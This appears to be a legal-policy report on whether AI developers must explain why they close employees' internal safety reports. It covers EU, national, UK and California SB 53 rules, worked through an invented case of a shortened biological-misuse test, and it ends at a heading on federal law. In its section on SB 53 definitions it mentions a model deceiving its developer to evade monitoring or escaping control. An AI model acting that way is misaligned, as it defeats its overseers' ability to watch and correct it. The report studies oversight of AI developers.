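# Giving reasons to internal whistleblowers when AI developers close their reports

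## How an employee's safety report moves from filing to closure

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out what those models can do and whether they are safe to release. The companies also publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing and limiting dangerous models. An employee who believes that the company has broken one of these rules, or is taking a risk it should not take, can usually report it through an internal channel such as a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or an anonymous web portal. Someone at the company looks into the report, and the company eventually closes it, which means it stops working on it. The message announcing this is the closure notice. In some notices the company explains what it found and why it stopped, while in others it says only that the matter is closed.

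*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, argues that insiders are probably the only way the public, regulators or even other staff would learn whether an AI company applies its voluntary safety standards. According to a 2021 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, three-quarters of the people who received awards under the programme had first raised the problem within their own organisations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI developers, cites this report in its open call *AI Companies*. The figure covers only successful securities cases, so it is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that the first answer a whistleblower gets is often an internal one.

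### Who counts as an internal whistleblower

Formal definitions of "whistleblower" include people who never go to the press. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), applies the word to anyone who reports suspected or actual wrongdoing and reasonably believes the information is true at the time. ISO reviewed this guideline in 2026 and kept it in force. The guideline allows companies to use a softer label, such as "speak up" or "raise a concern", so a researcher who fills in a form with that heading is still an internal whistleblower, even if they don't intend to tell anyone outside the company. Here, "reporter" means a person who reports a concern, not a journalist.

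The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), covers about as wide a range of people. Under its chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, a reporting person may be an employee, a self-employed contractor, a shareholder, a board member, a volunteer or a trainee, and may have left the job or not yet started it. American protections are patchier. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most existing protections cover employees, and a developer that had to include contractors and third parties might need additional reporting channels. This matters to AI developers because they bring in outside experts to test their models.

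Both ISO and the EU ask for reasonable belief at the time of reporting, so a person whose concern later turns out to be mistaken still counts as a whistleblower and has done nothing improper.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, drew public attention to the adequacy of internal channels with the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar risk-related criticism, support a culture of open criticism, and create a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies not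 to retaliate against people who go public "after other processes have failed".

None of these requests dealt with what the company should tell the reporter afterwards. The omission matters for the signatories' own scheme, because a reporter who is told only that the matter is closed has little way of knowing whether the process worked.

### The stages of a report

ISO divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. A finer division makes it easier to see where explanations fail to reach the employee.

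First the reporter files the report, orally or in writing. ISO distinguishes open reporting, confidential reporting (the recipient knows the reporter's identity but shares it with only a few people) and anonymous reporting. At the end of the process, a company can answer an anonymous reporter only if the channel carries messages both ways, as does the portal described in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The company should acknowledge the report soon after receiving it.

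In triage, the next step, someone reads the report, sorts it by type and urgency, and assigns it. These choices can determine the report's outcome. OpenAI, for example, has two tracks. It treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. But its examples of an "AI safety concern" include noncompliance with its safety framework, and the compliance team handles those concerns through a review with subject experts, which the company says is not a formal investigation. The same facts could plausibly be assigned to either track, depending on how the person doing triage interprets them.

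The inquiry establishes what happened, which may take months of interviews or ten minutes with a log file. Someone other than the investigator may then decide what the facts mean and how the company will respond. In OpenAI's misconduct track, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources and then reports to a manager, who has to agree on the outcome. A third person may write to the reporter. The reasoning can be lost at each handover, even if nobody decides to withhold it.

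Closure ends work on a report. It differs from ignoring the report, and the European Union lists closure of the procedure as one form of follow-up. A company may also offer internal review, in which someone who did not make the decision takes a second look at the closure, but many reporters cannot count on this. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies but found no information in it about appeals or where reporters can turn if they disagree with the outcome.

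### An invented example

The following case is invented, and the developer in it is not a real company.

On 14 September 2026, an evaluations researcher, someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, files a report through the developer's internal channel. The developer's safety framework called for a biological-misuse test of 200 tasks, but the researcher says the team ran only 40. On 9 October, the developer closes the report with the words "reviewed with appropriate stakeholders; no further action".

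A biological-misuse test measures how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The tests described in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, cover five stages of the work, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent. Using fewer tasks makes the score less precise. If a model solves half of the tasks, and the tasks are roughly a random sample of those that could have been set, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way with 40 tasks and about 7 with 200. This difference matters when a model scores just under the level that triggers extra safeguards, because 40 tasks are too few to show which side of that level it is on. A model that scores far below the level would probably stay below it with 200 tasks.

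So the researcher has a point worth answering, though not necessarily a correct one. There could be a good explanation for the smaller number.

### Four messages a reporter may receive

Between filing and closure, a company can tell the reporter four things. An acknowledgement confirms that the report arrived. A status message confirms that work continues. An outcome message gives the result, such as a changed procedure or the closure of the matter. Reasons explain that result, including what the company checked, what it found, which rule it applied and why it stopped there.

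The preamble to the European Union's directive says that reporters should be told about progress and outcome in all cases, and it separately mentions the grounds for the company's choice of follow-up. The directive's definition of "feedback" includes those grounds. A company's own promise can cover less. OpenAI commits to telling anonymous reporters of safety concerns when the review has concluded, and its compliance team more generally communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate", but neither commitment requires it to give reasons.

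Suppose the developer in the example had confirmed receipt on 15 September and told the researcher on 28 September that the review was under way. With the notice of 9 October, the researcher would have received three of the four messages promptly, but would still not know whether anyone had counted the tasks.

The closing words explain little, though they look like an explanation. "Reviewed with appropriate stakeholders" describes only vaguely who took part and leaves out what they concluded. "No further action" could mean that the developer had already acted or that it never did anything.

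### The usual grounds for closing a report

There is normally a reason for closing a report, even if the employee is told only the outcome and nobody has written the reason down. The European directive mentions lack of evidence and referral elsewhere. OpenAI's policy adds that the report is too vague or that the proper people have already decided the matter. The table lists these four reasons and three others that commonly arise. For each one, the right-hand column gives a version of the invented case in which it would be the true reason.

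| Ground | What the company has concluded | How it could apply to the 40-task report |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | This channel does not handle matters of this kind | Compliance staff regard the size of a test as a research question |
| Too vague | The report gives too little detail to start an inquiry | The researcher did not identify the model or the test run |
| Duplicate | An earlier report covers the same facts | A colleague reported the same run a week before |
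| Not substantiated | The evidence does not support the concern | Logs show 160 more tasks on a system the researcher could not see |
| Substantiated and fixed | The concern was right and the company has corrected the problem | The team ran the missing 160 tasks after the report came in |
| Referred elsewhere | Another team, procedure or authority should deal with it | Compliance passed the report to the group that oversees the safety framework |
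| Judgement already made | Somebody entitled to decide the matter has decided it | The head of testing approved a 40-task version before the run |

The notice of 9 October fits most of these rows, which matters because they call for different responses from the researcher. If the report was too vague, the researcher should send the details. If the developer has fixed the problem, or the researcher learns about the other 160 tasks, the researcher can stop worrying. If the head of testing approved a smaller test, the researcher may want to argue that this was a mistake or that the framework did not allow it. A researcher who cannot tell which row applies has to guess, and may well assume the worst.

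A company that closes a report as out of scope, too vague, duplicate or referred elsewhere has not judged whether the test fell short. "Not substantiated" is ambiguous because it covers both evidence against the concern and a lack of evidence either way. Duplicates also need some care, because a second report may contain something the first one lacked. The European Union lets member states allow public authorities to close a repetitive report if it adds no meaningful new information, but that passage of the preamble does not mention companies.

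### When somebody has already made the judgement

Many AI safety reports fall under the last row of the table. They concern lawful conduct whose risk is uncertain, and the company has given a particular person or committee the power to decide whether to accept that risk. By contrast, nobody at the company has the authority to answer a report of false accounts by saying that the right people approved them.

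OpenAI's safety framework shows how this works. A body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership takes the final decision. Test scores inform the finding that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, but the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company takes a similar approach to residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It considers the scale and probability of harm, looks at how well the safeguards work and adds a safety margin. No formula turns those inputs into a yes or a no. Two competent researchers could read the same results and disagree about a release without either of them having broken a rule. (OpenAI wrote this second framework to meet new legal requirements in California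 and the EU, so some departures from a published procedure may now be legal questions as well.)

Under OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, the compliance team may find that the matter is one of business or policy, and that the proper people have settled it or are settling it, "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". There is a decent case for closing a report on this ground. If a reporting channel reopened every contested release, one unhappy employee could stall any of them, and the reporter may have seen only part of the evidence. Transformer considers executives' fear of an unmanageable company legitimate. OpenAI also tells its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, and asks them to consider whether the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That seems a fair test, but a reporter cannot apply it if nobody has shared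 the reasoning behind the decision.

The reasoning will often already exist in writing. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The ground also depends on checkable facts. OpenAI says its review aims to find out whether the right decision makers have decided, or are deciding, with sufficient information. For the 40-task test, that means finding out who approved the smaller number and whether the framework let them do so, since the authority to accept a risk does not automatically include the authority to waive a written test requirement. It also means finding out what the person who signed off the model knew. If they believed the team had run all 200 tasks, nobody made the judgement the developer is relying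 on.

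## Duties to inform the reporter in European and British law

In the European Union, a company with 50 or more workers generally has to tell an employee why it closed their report about a breach of EU law. The United Kingdom has no such general rule. The EU duty comes from Directive (EU) 2019/1937, but no single sentence states it, so a compliance officer who reads only the article on internal procedures could miss it.

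A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so an employee in Dublin relies on an Irish statute and an employee in Munich on a German one. National laws may give reporters more protection than the directive does, but not less.

### How the directive produces a duty to give reasons

Article 9 of the European Union's directive requires a company to acknowledge an internal report within seven days, name an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within a reasonable time, at most three months after the acknowledgement. If the company sends no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven days.

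Article 5 defines "follow-up" to include closing the procedure, and "feedback" to include the grounds for the follow-up. When a company closes a report, the feedback it must give under Article 9 therefore has to include its grounds for closing it, although Article 9 itself does not mention reasons.

The directive is more explicit about public authorities than about companies. Under Article 11, an authority that closes a report as clearly minor or repetitive must notify the reporter of the decision and the reasons for it. Article 9 has no matching sentence, so a company's lawyer could argue that the legislators wanted reasons only from authorities. But the definition of feedback applies to companies as well. Recital 57, a numbered paragraph in the directive's preamble, also deals specifically with internal reporting, and it lists closure for lack of evidence "or other grounds" as a kind of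 follow-up that the company should explain.

A duty to give reasons is harder to derive when a company closes a report late. Suppose the company writes in the second month that it has opened an inquiry because the allegation looks serious, then closes the report in the eighth month. The first message counts as feedback because it contains an action and a ground. Article 9 does not clearly require a second round of feedback, whereas Article 11 obliges authorities to communicate the final outcome of their investigations. Under the preamble, reporters should learn the outcome in every case and, if the company is still deciding after three months, what further feedback to expect. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. An employee therefore has a firmer claim to reasons after a quick closure than after a long inquiry, even though long inquiries are probably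 the more serious ones.

Enforcement is also weak. Article 23 requires penalties for people and companies that obstruct reporting, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporter's identity. It does not require penalties for failing to give feedback, so each state can choose whether to punish that.

### How detailed the grounds have to be

The directive sets no minimum for the reasons a company must give when it closes a report. On a narrow reading, "closed for lack of evidence" is enough, since the preamble gives almost those words as an example. The preamble also says the company will "possibly" share an inquiry's findings, so a reporter cannot insist on seeing the investigator's file.

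The rule's purpose suggests that companies should give more than a label. According to Recital 57, they should inform reporters "in the most comprehensive way possible", because this builds trust and makes unnecessary further reports or public disclosures less likely. A phrase that leaves the reporter guessing does neither. A reasonable middle reading is that the company has to identify the ground it actually relied on and connect it to the allegation. For the 40-task report from the invented example, a good answer would be "Logs show that the team ran the other 160 tasks on a second system", which is hardly longer than a weak answer such as "not substantiated".

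The preamble allows a company to withhold information that would prejudice an inquiry or affect the rights of the accused person. The directive gives that person the presumption of innocence and the right to a defence, and it does not affect rules on classified information and legal privilege. These limits justify leaving out names, disciplinary measures or legal advice, but rarely everything. For example, a developer may have good security reasons for not circulating the questions in a biological-misuse test, but it can still confirm how many the model answered.

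### Which employees can claim an answer

The directive protects more people than it entitles to an answer. Contractors, shareholders and job applicants all have protection from retaliation, but Article 8 only requires companies to open their internal channels to their own workers, and lets them decide whether to admit the others. An outside expert a developer hires to test a model may therefore have no internal channel to use and no right to feedback from the company. Anonymous reporters may also have no right to feedback, because each member state decides whether companies must accept and follow up on anonymous reports. They still have protection from retaliation if their identity later comes out.

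The threshold of 50 workers applies to each legal entity, so employees of an American developer's small European subsidiary may have no legal right to an internal reporting channel or to feedback from one. They can still report directly to a public authority, with the same protection from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish companies and have announced offices in Paris and Munich. OpenAI's reporting policy applies its EU terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees.

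A subsidiary can have someone else handle reports, but it remains responsible for giving the reporter feedback. The directive permits third parties to run a reporting channel, and it allows companies with 50 to 249 workers to share staff for receiving and investigating reports, provided each company still makes sure the reporter gets feedback. Under German law, companies in a corporate group may use a reporting office at another group company, according to a brochure by the accounting firm Ebner Stolz (2024). So a compliance team in San Francisco might investigate a report from Munich, but the German company would still be responsible if the team failed to reply.

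### Rules in Ireland, Germany and France

Ireland implemented the directive by amending its Protected Disclosures Act 2014. Germany passed a new statute, the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (HinSchG), in 2023. France amended its existing whistleblower law and set out the procedure in decree 2022-1284.

| Country | Acknowledgement | Feedback | Reasons for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | In writing within 7 days | Within 3 months, then every 3 months until closure if the reporter asks in writing | In writing, as soon as practicable, if an initial assessment finds no prima facie evidence of wrongdoing |
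| Germany | Within 7 days | Within 3 months | Part of the feedback, as far as they do not harm an inquiry or the rights of people named in the report |
| France | In writing within 7 working days | In writing within 3 months | Grounds for the measures taken, and a separate written notice that the file is closed |

The Irish rule is the clearest for a reporter whose report is closed without action. An Irish company can close a report if it finds no prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would support the allegation if nobody rebutted it. The company must put the decision and its reasons in writing, and it cannot wait until the end of the three months if it could write sooner. The reporter's right to ask for further feedback also largely fixes the directive's weakness on long inquiries.

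Germany's version is closer to the directive. Section 18 of the HinSchG lists closing the procedure, for lack of evidence or for other reasons, among the possible follow-up measures. Section 17 requires the company to tell the reporter which measures it has taken or plans to take, and why. Together, the two sections make explicit a duty to explain closure that readers of the directive have to infer from its definitions. They also make the limits in the directive's preamble binding, which gives a German company a firmer basis for withholding details.

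French law is most useful for AI safety because of its scope, which lets whistleblowers report a threat or harm to the general interest as well as a crime or a breach of the law. A researcher in Paris who believes that a lawful release is dangerous could plausibly qualify, whereas the directive alone would require a link to EU law.

### Breaches of the AI Act since August 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

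That date looked uncertain for a time because the EU was revising the Act's timetable. The resulting amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change the general application date (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), which is the date that governs Article 87.

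It is disputed whether the directive protects people who reported breaches of the AI Act before August 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission's position was that protection from retaliation did not automatically extend to AI Act reports until then. The AI Whistleblower Initiative disagreed in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive already covered product safety. The dispute still matters to anyone whose employer punished them over an earlier report.

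National law may be another weak point. Germany added AI Act breaches to the list in section 2 of the HinSchG by a statute published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, on 28 July. The statute took effect the next day, less than a week before the deadline. The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that other states may be late. An employee in such a state could cite Article 87, which is part of a regulation and so needs no national law to take effect. But the article refers to a directive that places duties on governments, and a private employer might dispute whether it owes anything until its national parliament has acted. This is less of a concern for Irish employees, because their statute already covers failures to comply with legal obligations in general.

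For the largest developers, the relevant duties concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce their risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models put on the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Two researchers who report the same shortcut in testing could therefore have different legal positions if one of them works on an older model.

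### Safety concerns that still fall outside

Article 87 covers infringements of the AI Act, and much worrying conduct does not infringe it. A developer may lawfully release a model that some of its staff consider too risky, or break a promise that no law requires it to keep. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) and systems exclusively for military or national security purposes. In these cases the employee would need a different EU law or a broader national statute such as the French one.

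The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules, even if it is not strictly unlawful. Suppose the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate a model and the developer runs a test too small to show anything. Even if the developer said it had carried out an evaluation, the employee could argue that the test defeated the purpose of the requirement.

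The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the report falls within the directive's scope and that the facts reported are true. Reports may also concern potential breaches and rest on reasonable suspicion. A developer that closes a report because it considers it out of scope would be wise to tell the reporter that this is the reason, since the reporter may disagree about the scope.

### The 40-task report in Dublin

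Suppose the researcher in the invented example works for the developer's Irish company, which has more than 50 workers. The model came onto the EU market in 2026 and is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The team that ran the shortened test is in California, but the directive still covers the report because it also applies to breaches at another organisation with which the reporter is in contact through work.

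The researcher filed the report on 14 September 2026, so the developer had to acknowledge it by 21 September. If the developer acknowledged it on 21 September or not at all, feedback is due by 21 December. If the developer acknowledged it on 15 September, feedback is due by 15 December.

The notice of 9 October, "reviewed with appropriate stakeholders; no further action", arrived well before either date, but it gives no grounds. The developer might argue that the review was itself the ground, since suitable people looked at the matter and saw no need to act. But that describes how the developer reached its decision without explaining why they saw no need to act.

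On the better reading, the notice does not satisfy the directive, but the developer can still correct the omission with a second message before the directive's deadline in December. Irish law is stricter. If the developer closed the report because an initial assessment found no prima facie evidence, it owed the researcher written reasons as soon as practicable. It evidently had some basis for its decision on 9 October, so it could probably have written its reasons down that day.

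The developer could argue that the report never concerned a breach of law if its 200-task rule was purely voluntary and the smaller test still met the requirements of the AI Act. The researcher would then have to show a reasonable suspicion of a breach, or rely on another ground in the Irish statute, such as danger to health or safety.

### Taking the concern to an authority

A reporter who receives no reasons from the company can go to a public authority. Article 10 of the European Union's directive allows people to do this whether or not they have used the internal channel first. In Ireland, one option is the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, an official who passes reports to the right regulator. An authority that cannot deal with a breach must send the report to one that can and tell the reporter that it has done so.

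Authorities owe the reporter more than companies do. They must acknowledge the report within seven days, with narrow exceptions, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation. An employee who gets no explanation from the developer may therefore get one from an authority, which may also have the power to demand the test logs.

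Insiders can also report AI Act breaches to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, through an online channel it opened in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people with a professional connection to model providers. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and the office can ask questions and send updates through a secure inbox. According to eucrim, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It should give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

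AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, reports that three designated staff members receive the reports. It also points out that people outside the EU can use the tool, but that EU protection from retaliation covers only those whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco would have to rely on the AI Office's confidentiality and on American law. (The Commission runs a separate European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* for complaints about AI providers, so an insider should check which form is on the screen.)

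The office could do little with such reports at first. According to Wilson Sonsini, it gained formal powers to investigate and enforce only on 2 August 2026, after a year of helping companies to comply. The July amendment added detailed powers over AI systems that the office supervises directly. The office can now fine companies that give misleading answers to its requests for information. If it opens a proceeding against a system it supervises directly and finds no case, it must close the matter by a formal decision, and it publishes the main content of these decisions. An employer's closure notice need not be public, but the office's practice weakens the argument that a closed case is too delicate to explain.

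### When the reporter may go public

Article 15 of the directive protects people who take a concern to the press or the public, but only under certain conditions. Ordinarily, the person must first report to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company. Public disclosure is then protected if nobody takes appropriate action within the feedback deadline.

An unsatisfactory closure notice from the company is therefore not enough by itself to open this route. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff describes the condition as a report made "internally and/or to a competent authority", which an employee could misread as meaning that the internal report suffices. If the Dublin researcher went to an Irish authority on 12 October 2026, the authority would have until about the middle of January 2027 to respond, or the middle of April in a difficult case, and the route would open only then.

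A report made only to the AI Office probably counts as an external report under the directive. The directive defines a competent authority as a national one, but it protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as other external reporters. A cautious reporter who might later go public could also report to a national authority to avoid a dispute over whether the first report counts.

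Recital 79 of the EU directive's preamble treats whether the action was "appropriate" as an objective question. The answer depends on whether somebody properly assessed the allegation and dealt with any breach, not on whether the reporter is satisfied. An authority may close a clearly minor case without further action and still have responded appropriately. A reporter who has received no reasons cannot tell whether the developer investigated thoroughly and found the missing 160 tasks. If it did, a newspaper story would be wrong and might be unprotected, so the reporter bears much of the legal risk of guessing.

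A person can skip these steps if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also skip them if reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence. A biological weapon would cause irreversible damage, but a test with too few tasks leaves it uncertain whether the danger exists. The researcher's case would be much stronger if the model had scored close to the developer's limit and the release were days away.

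Confidentiality agreements do not remove these rights. A person who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking such an agreement if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This requirement limits what they can publish. To show that the team ran only 40 tasks, the researcher might need to release a line from a log file, but would not need to release the questions about pathogens.

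If the developer then fires or demotes the researcher, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once the researcher shows that they made the report and suffered harm. The court presumes that the report caused the harm unless the developer proves that it had good grounds for its decision. A dated explanation of why it closed the report would help the developer show that it took the concern seriously, but it would still have to justify the firing or demotion.

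### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the EU directive does not apply. EU law stopped binding the UK at the end of 2020, almost a year before member states had to implement the directive, and Parliament has not passed an equivalent law.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects whistleblowers in Britain through rules Parliament added in 1998. To qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and danger to anyone's health or safety. The last category could cover a dangerous model even if its developer has broken no law. An employer may not fire the worker or treat them badly because of the disclosure, and an employment tribunal can award compensation if it does.

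The Act does not require an employer to acknowledge a report, investigate it or explain its closure. Some industries have stricter rules; the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, expects larger financial firms to give whistleblowers feedback where this is feasible and appropriate. AI developers have no comparable obligation, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London who received the notice of 9 October could not bring a tribunal complaint based only on the lack of reasons.

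Silence can still have legal consequences for a British employer. The Act protects some disclosures to the press, including some by workers who have already told their employer substantially the same thing. Unlike the ordinary EU route, this one does not require the worker to go to a regulator first. The worker must believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances. In judging reasonableness, a tribunal considers what the employer did, or could reasonably have done, about the first report. A developer that had explained its decision would find it easier to argue that the worker had no good reason to go further.

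Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 made explicit that a report of sexual harassment can qualify for protection, but it did not give whistleblowers a general right to feedback. A London researcher who wants an answer about a model on the European market can report through the AI Office's tool, whose users the office has promised feedback, but any protection for doing so would depend on British law.

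## Duties to inform the reporter in United States law

No American law clearly gives a researcher at an AI developer the right to know why the company closed a safety report. California law comes closest. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to send certain employees a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done, but the statute does not mention reasons. Federal law requires less, even of companies listed on a stock exchange.

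California's statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts a developer's duties to publish and follow a safety framework in the Business and Professions Code, and employees' reporting rights in the Labor Code, from section 1107 onward. This split affects what happens to a developer that sends no update.

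### Who counts as a covered employee

The right to updates belongs to "covered employees", whom Section 1107, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be harm caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

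An evaluations researcher who tests for biological misuse clearly fits the definition, but many colleagues could not be sure that they do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading would cover anyone responsible for information security, since they help protect the model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The institute expects that a court may have to decide.

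Legislators deliberately narrowed the protected group. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill protected "an employee" and that a later one changed this to "a covered employee". Contractors have no rights under the section, although the institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period could argue that they are really an employee. An outside expert who tests models for a few weeks would struggle to make that argument.

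SB 53 bans retaliation by any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have to run an anonymous channel and send updates. In January 2026, the institute could publicly identify only one, OpenAI. That count is probably out of date, but developers do not always publish how much computing power they use, so their staff may know whether the law applies before the public does.

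### What a covered employee can report

The anonymous channel covers two kinds of concern. One is that the developer's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

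This threshold is high, and an employee would find it hard to calculate whether a risk meets it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths does not meet it, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either.

The other kind of concern, that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, is often easier to show. Those rules require a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a researcher who reports that the company skipped a test it had promised to run may be reporting a breach of state law, even though no law required the company to promise that test.

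Section 1107.1 sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. According to the text on FindLaw, employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the section if the developer identified and punished them. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid developers from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that developers can probably work out who wrote many anonymous reports, especially if only covered employees have access to the channel.

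The section requires updates on reports made through the anonymous channel, so the channel has to allow communication in both directions. The section does not clearly require updates on a concern raised informally with a manager. An employee who wants updates is therefore better off using the channel, even after telling a manager.

The developer must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in the report. It must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work (with an equivalent for new and remote staff) or by sending them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it.

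### Whether "status" and "actions" include reasons

Section 1107.1 requires a monthly update on the status of the investigation and the actions the developer has taken in response. Read literally, the section does not require reasons. A developer could comply by reporting that the investigation is closed and, if true, that it took no action. Greenberg Traurig's client summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), describes the duty in much the same terms and does not add a requirement to give reasons.

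Other parts of SB 53 support the literal reading. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document must describe its justification for the redaction, as far as security allows. Because legislators required explanations in these cases, a court could infer that they deliberately chose not to require one in the employee's update.

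An employee's lawyer could reply that an inquiry is itself an action taken in response to the report. The developer would then have to say what its investigators did, which often reveals the reason. For example, a researcher who learns that compliance staff checked the logs and found another 160 tasks doesn't need a separate explanation. The lawyer could add that the update is part of what the section calls a "reasonable internal process", and that SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one purpose of the updates is to let an employee follow up, outside the company if necessary, when the response is insufficient. An employee who is told only that the report is "closed" can't judge whether the response was sufficient.

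The literal reading is probably right about reasons, because the contrast with the rest of the statute is hard to explain otherwise. But the duty to report actions still rules out the least informative notices, because a developer that looked at the test logs, interviewed the test team or changed a procedure has to say so.

An update on status and actions helps least when somebody with authority has already made the judgement that the report questions. Suppose the developer writes, "The head of testing reviewed the 40-task run and approved it; the company has taken no other action." This reply probably complies with SB 53 because it gives both the status and the actions, but the researcher still doesn't know why the head of testing thought 40 tasks were enough.

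SB 53 also sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing the inquiry, and it does not expressly require a closure notice. A developer presumably has to mention the closure in its next monthly update, since the status has changed. The section does not specify when the updates may stop, but the sensible reading is that they end once the developer has reported the closure and all the actions it took.

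### What enforces the monthly update

A developer that fails to send employees updates faces little legal risk. SB 53's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, covers failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents and failing to follow the published framework. Those violations fall under the Business and Professions Code, but the duty to update employees is in the Labor Code, so the penalty does not directly apply to it.

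An employee could try suing over missing or late updates. Section 1107.1, which contains the duty to send updates, allows a court to award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who brings "a successful action for a violation of this ...". A covered employee who has sued can also seek an injunction ordering the developer to send the updates. But the drafters seem to have been thinking of retaliation. For example, they told judges to consider the chilling effect on other employees, and they preserved the developer's right to discipline someone for unrelated conduct. It is uncertain whether a judge would use these powers over a late update. The duty is also designed for people who want to stay anonymous, but to enforce it they would need to reveal their identity to a lawyer, and perhaps to the court.

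Other Labor Code penalties add little. The Institute for Law & AI cites fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but the provision it relies on concerns retaliation. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for penalties over many Labor Code violations and might apply here, though its default penalties are small.

The $1 million penalty can apply indirectly to a failure to inform reporters. A large developer's framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety procedures. If the developer promises there to update reporters or give them reasons, breaking the promise is a failure to comply with the framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue. The prospect of a lawsuit gives employees reason to want such a promise in the framework, and it may make a cautious company lawyer prefer to put the promise in an internal policy.

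In practice, the quarterly report to directors may have more effect than any penalty. A director would see the complaint about 40 tasks alongside the answer "no further action" and could ask what the investigators had found. This depends on directors reading the reports with some care.

### What federal law leaves open

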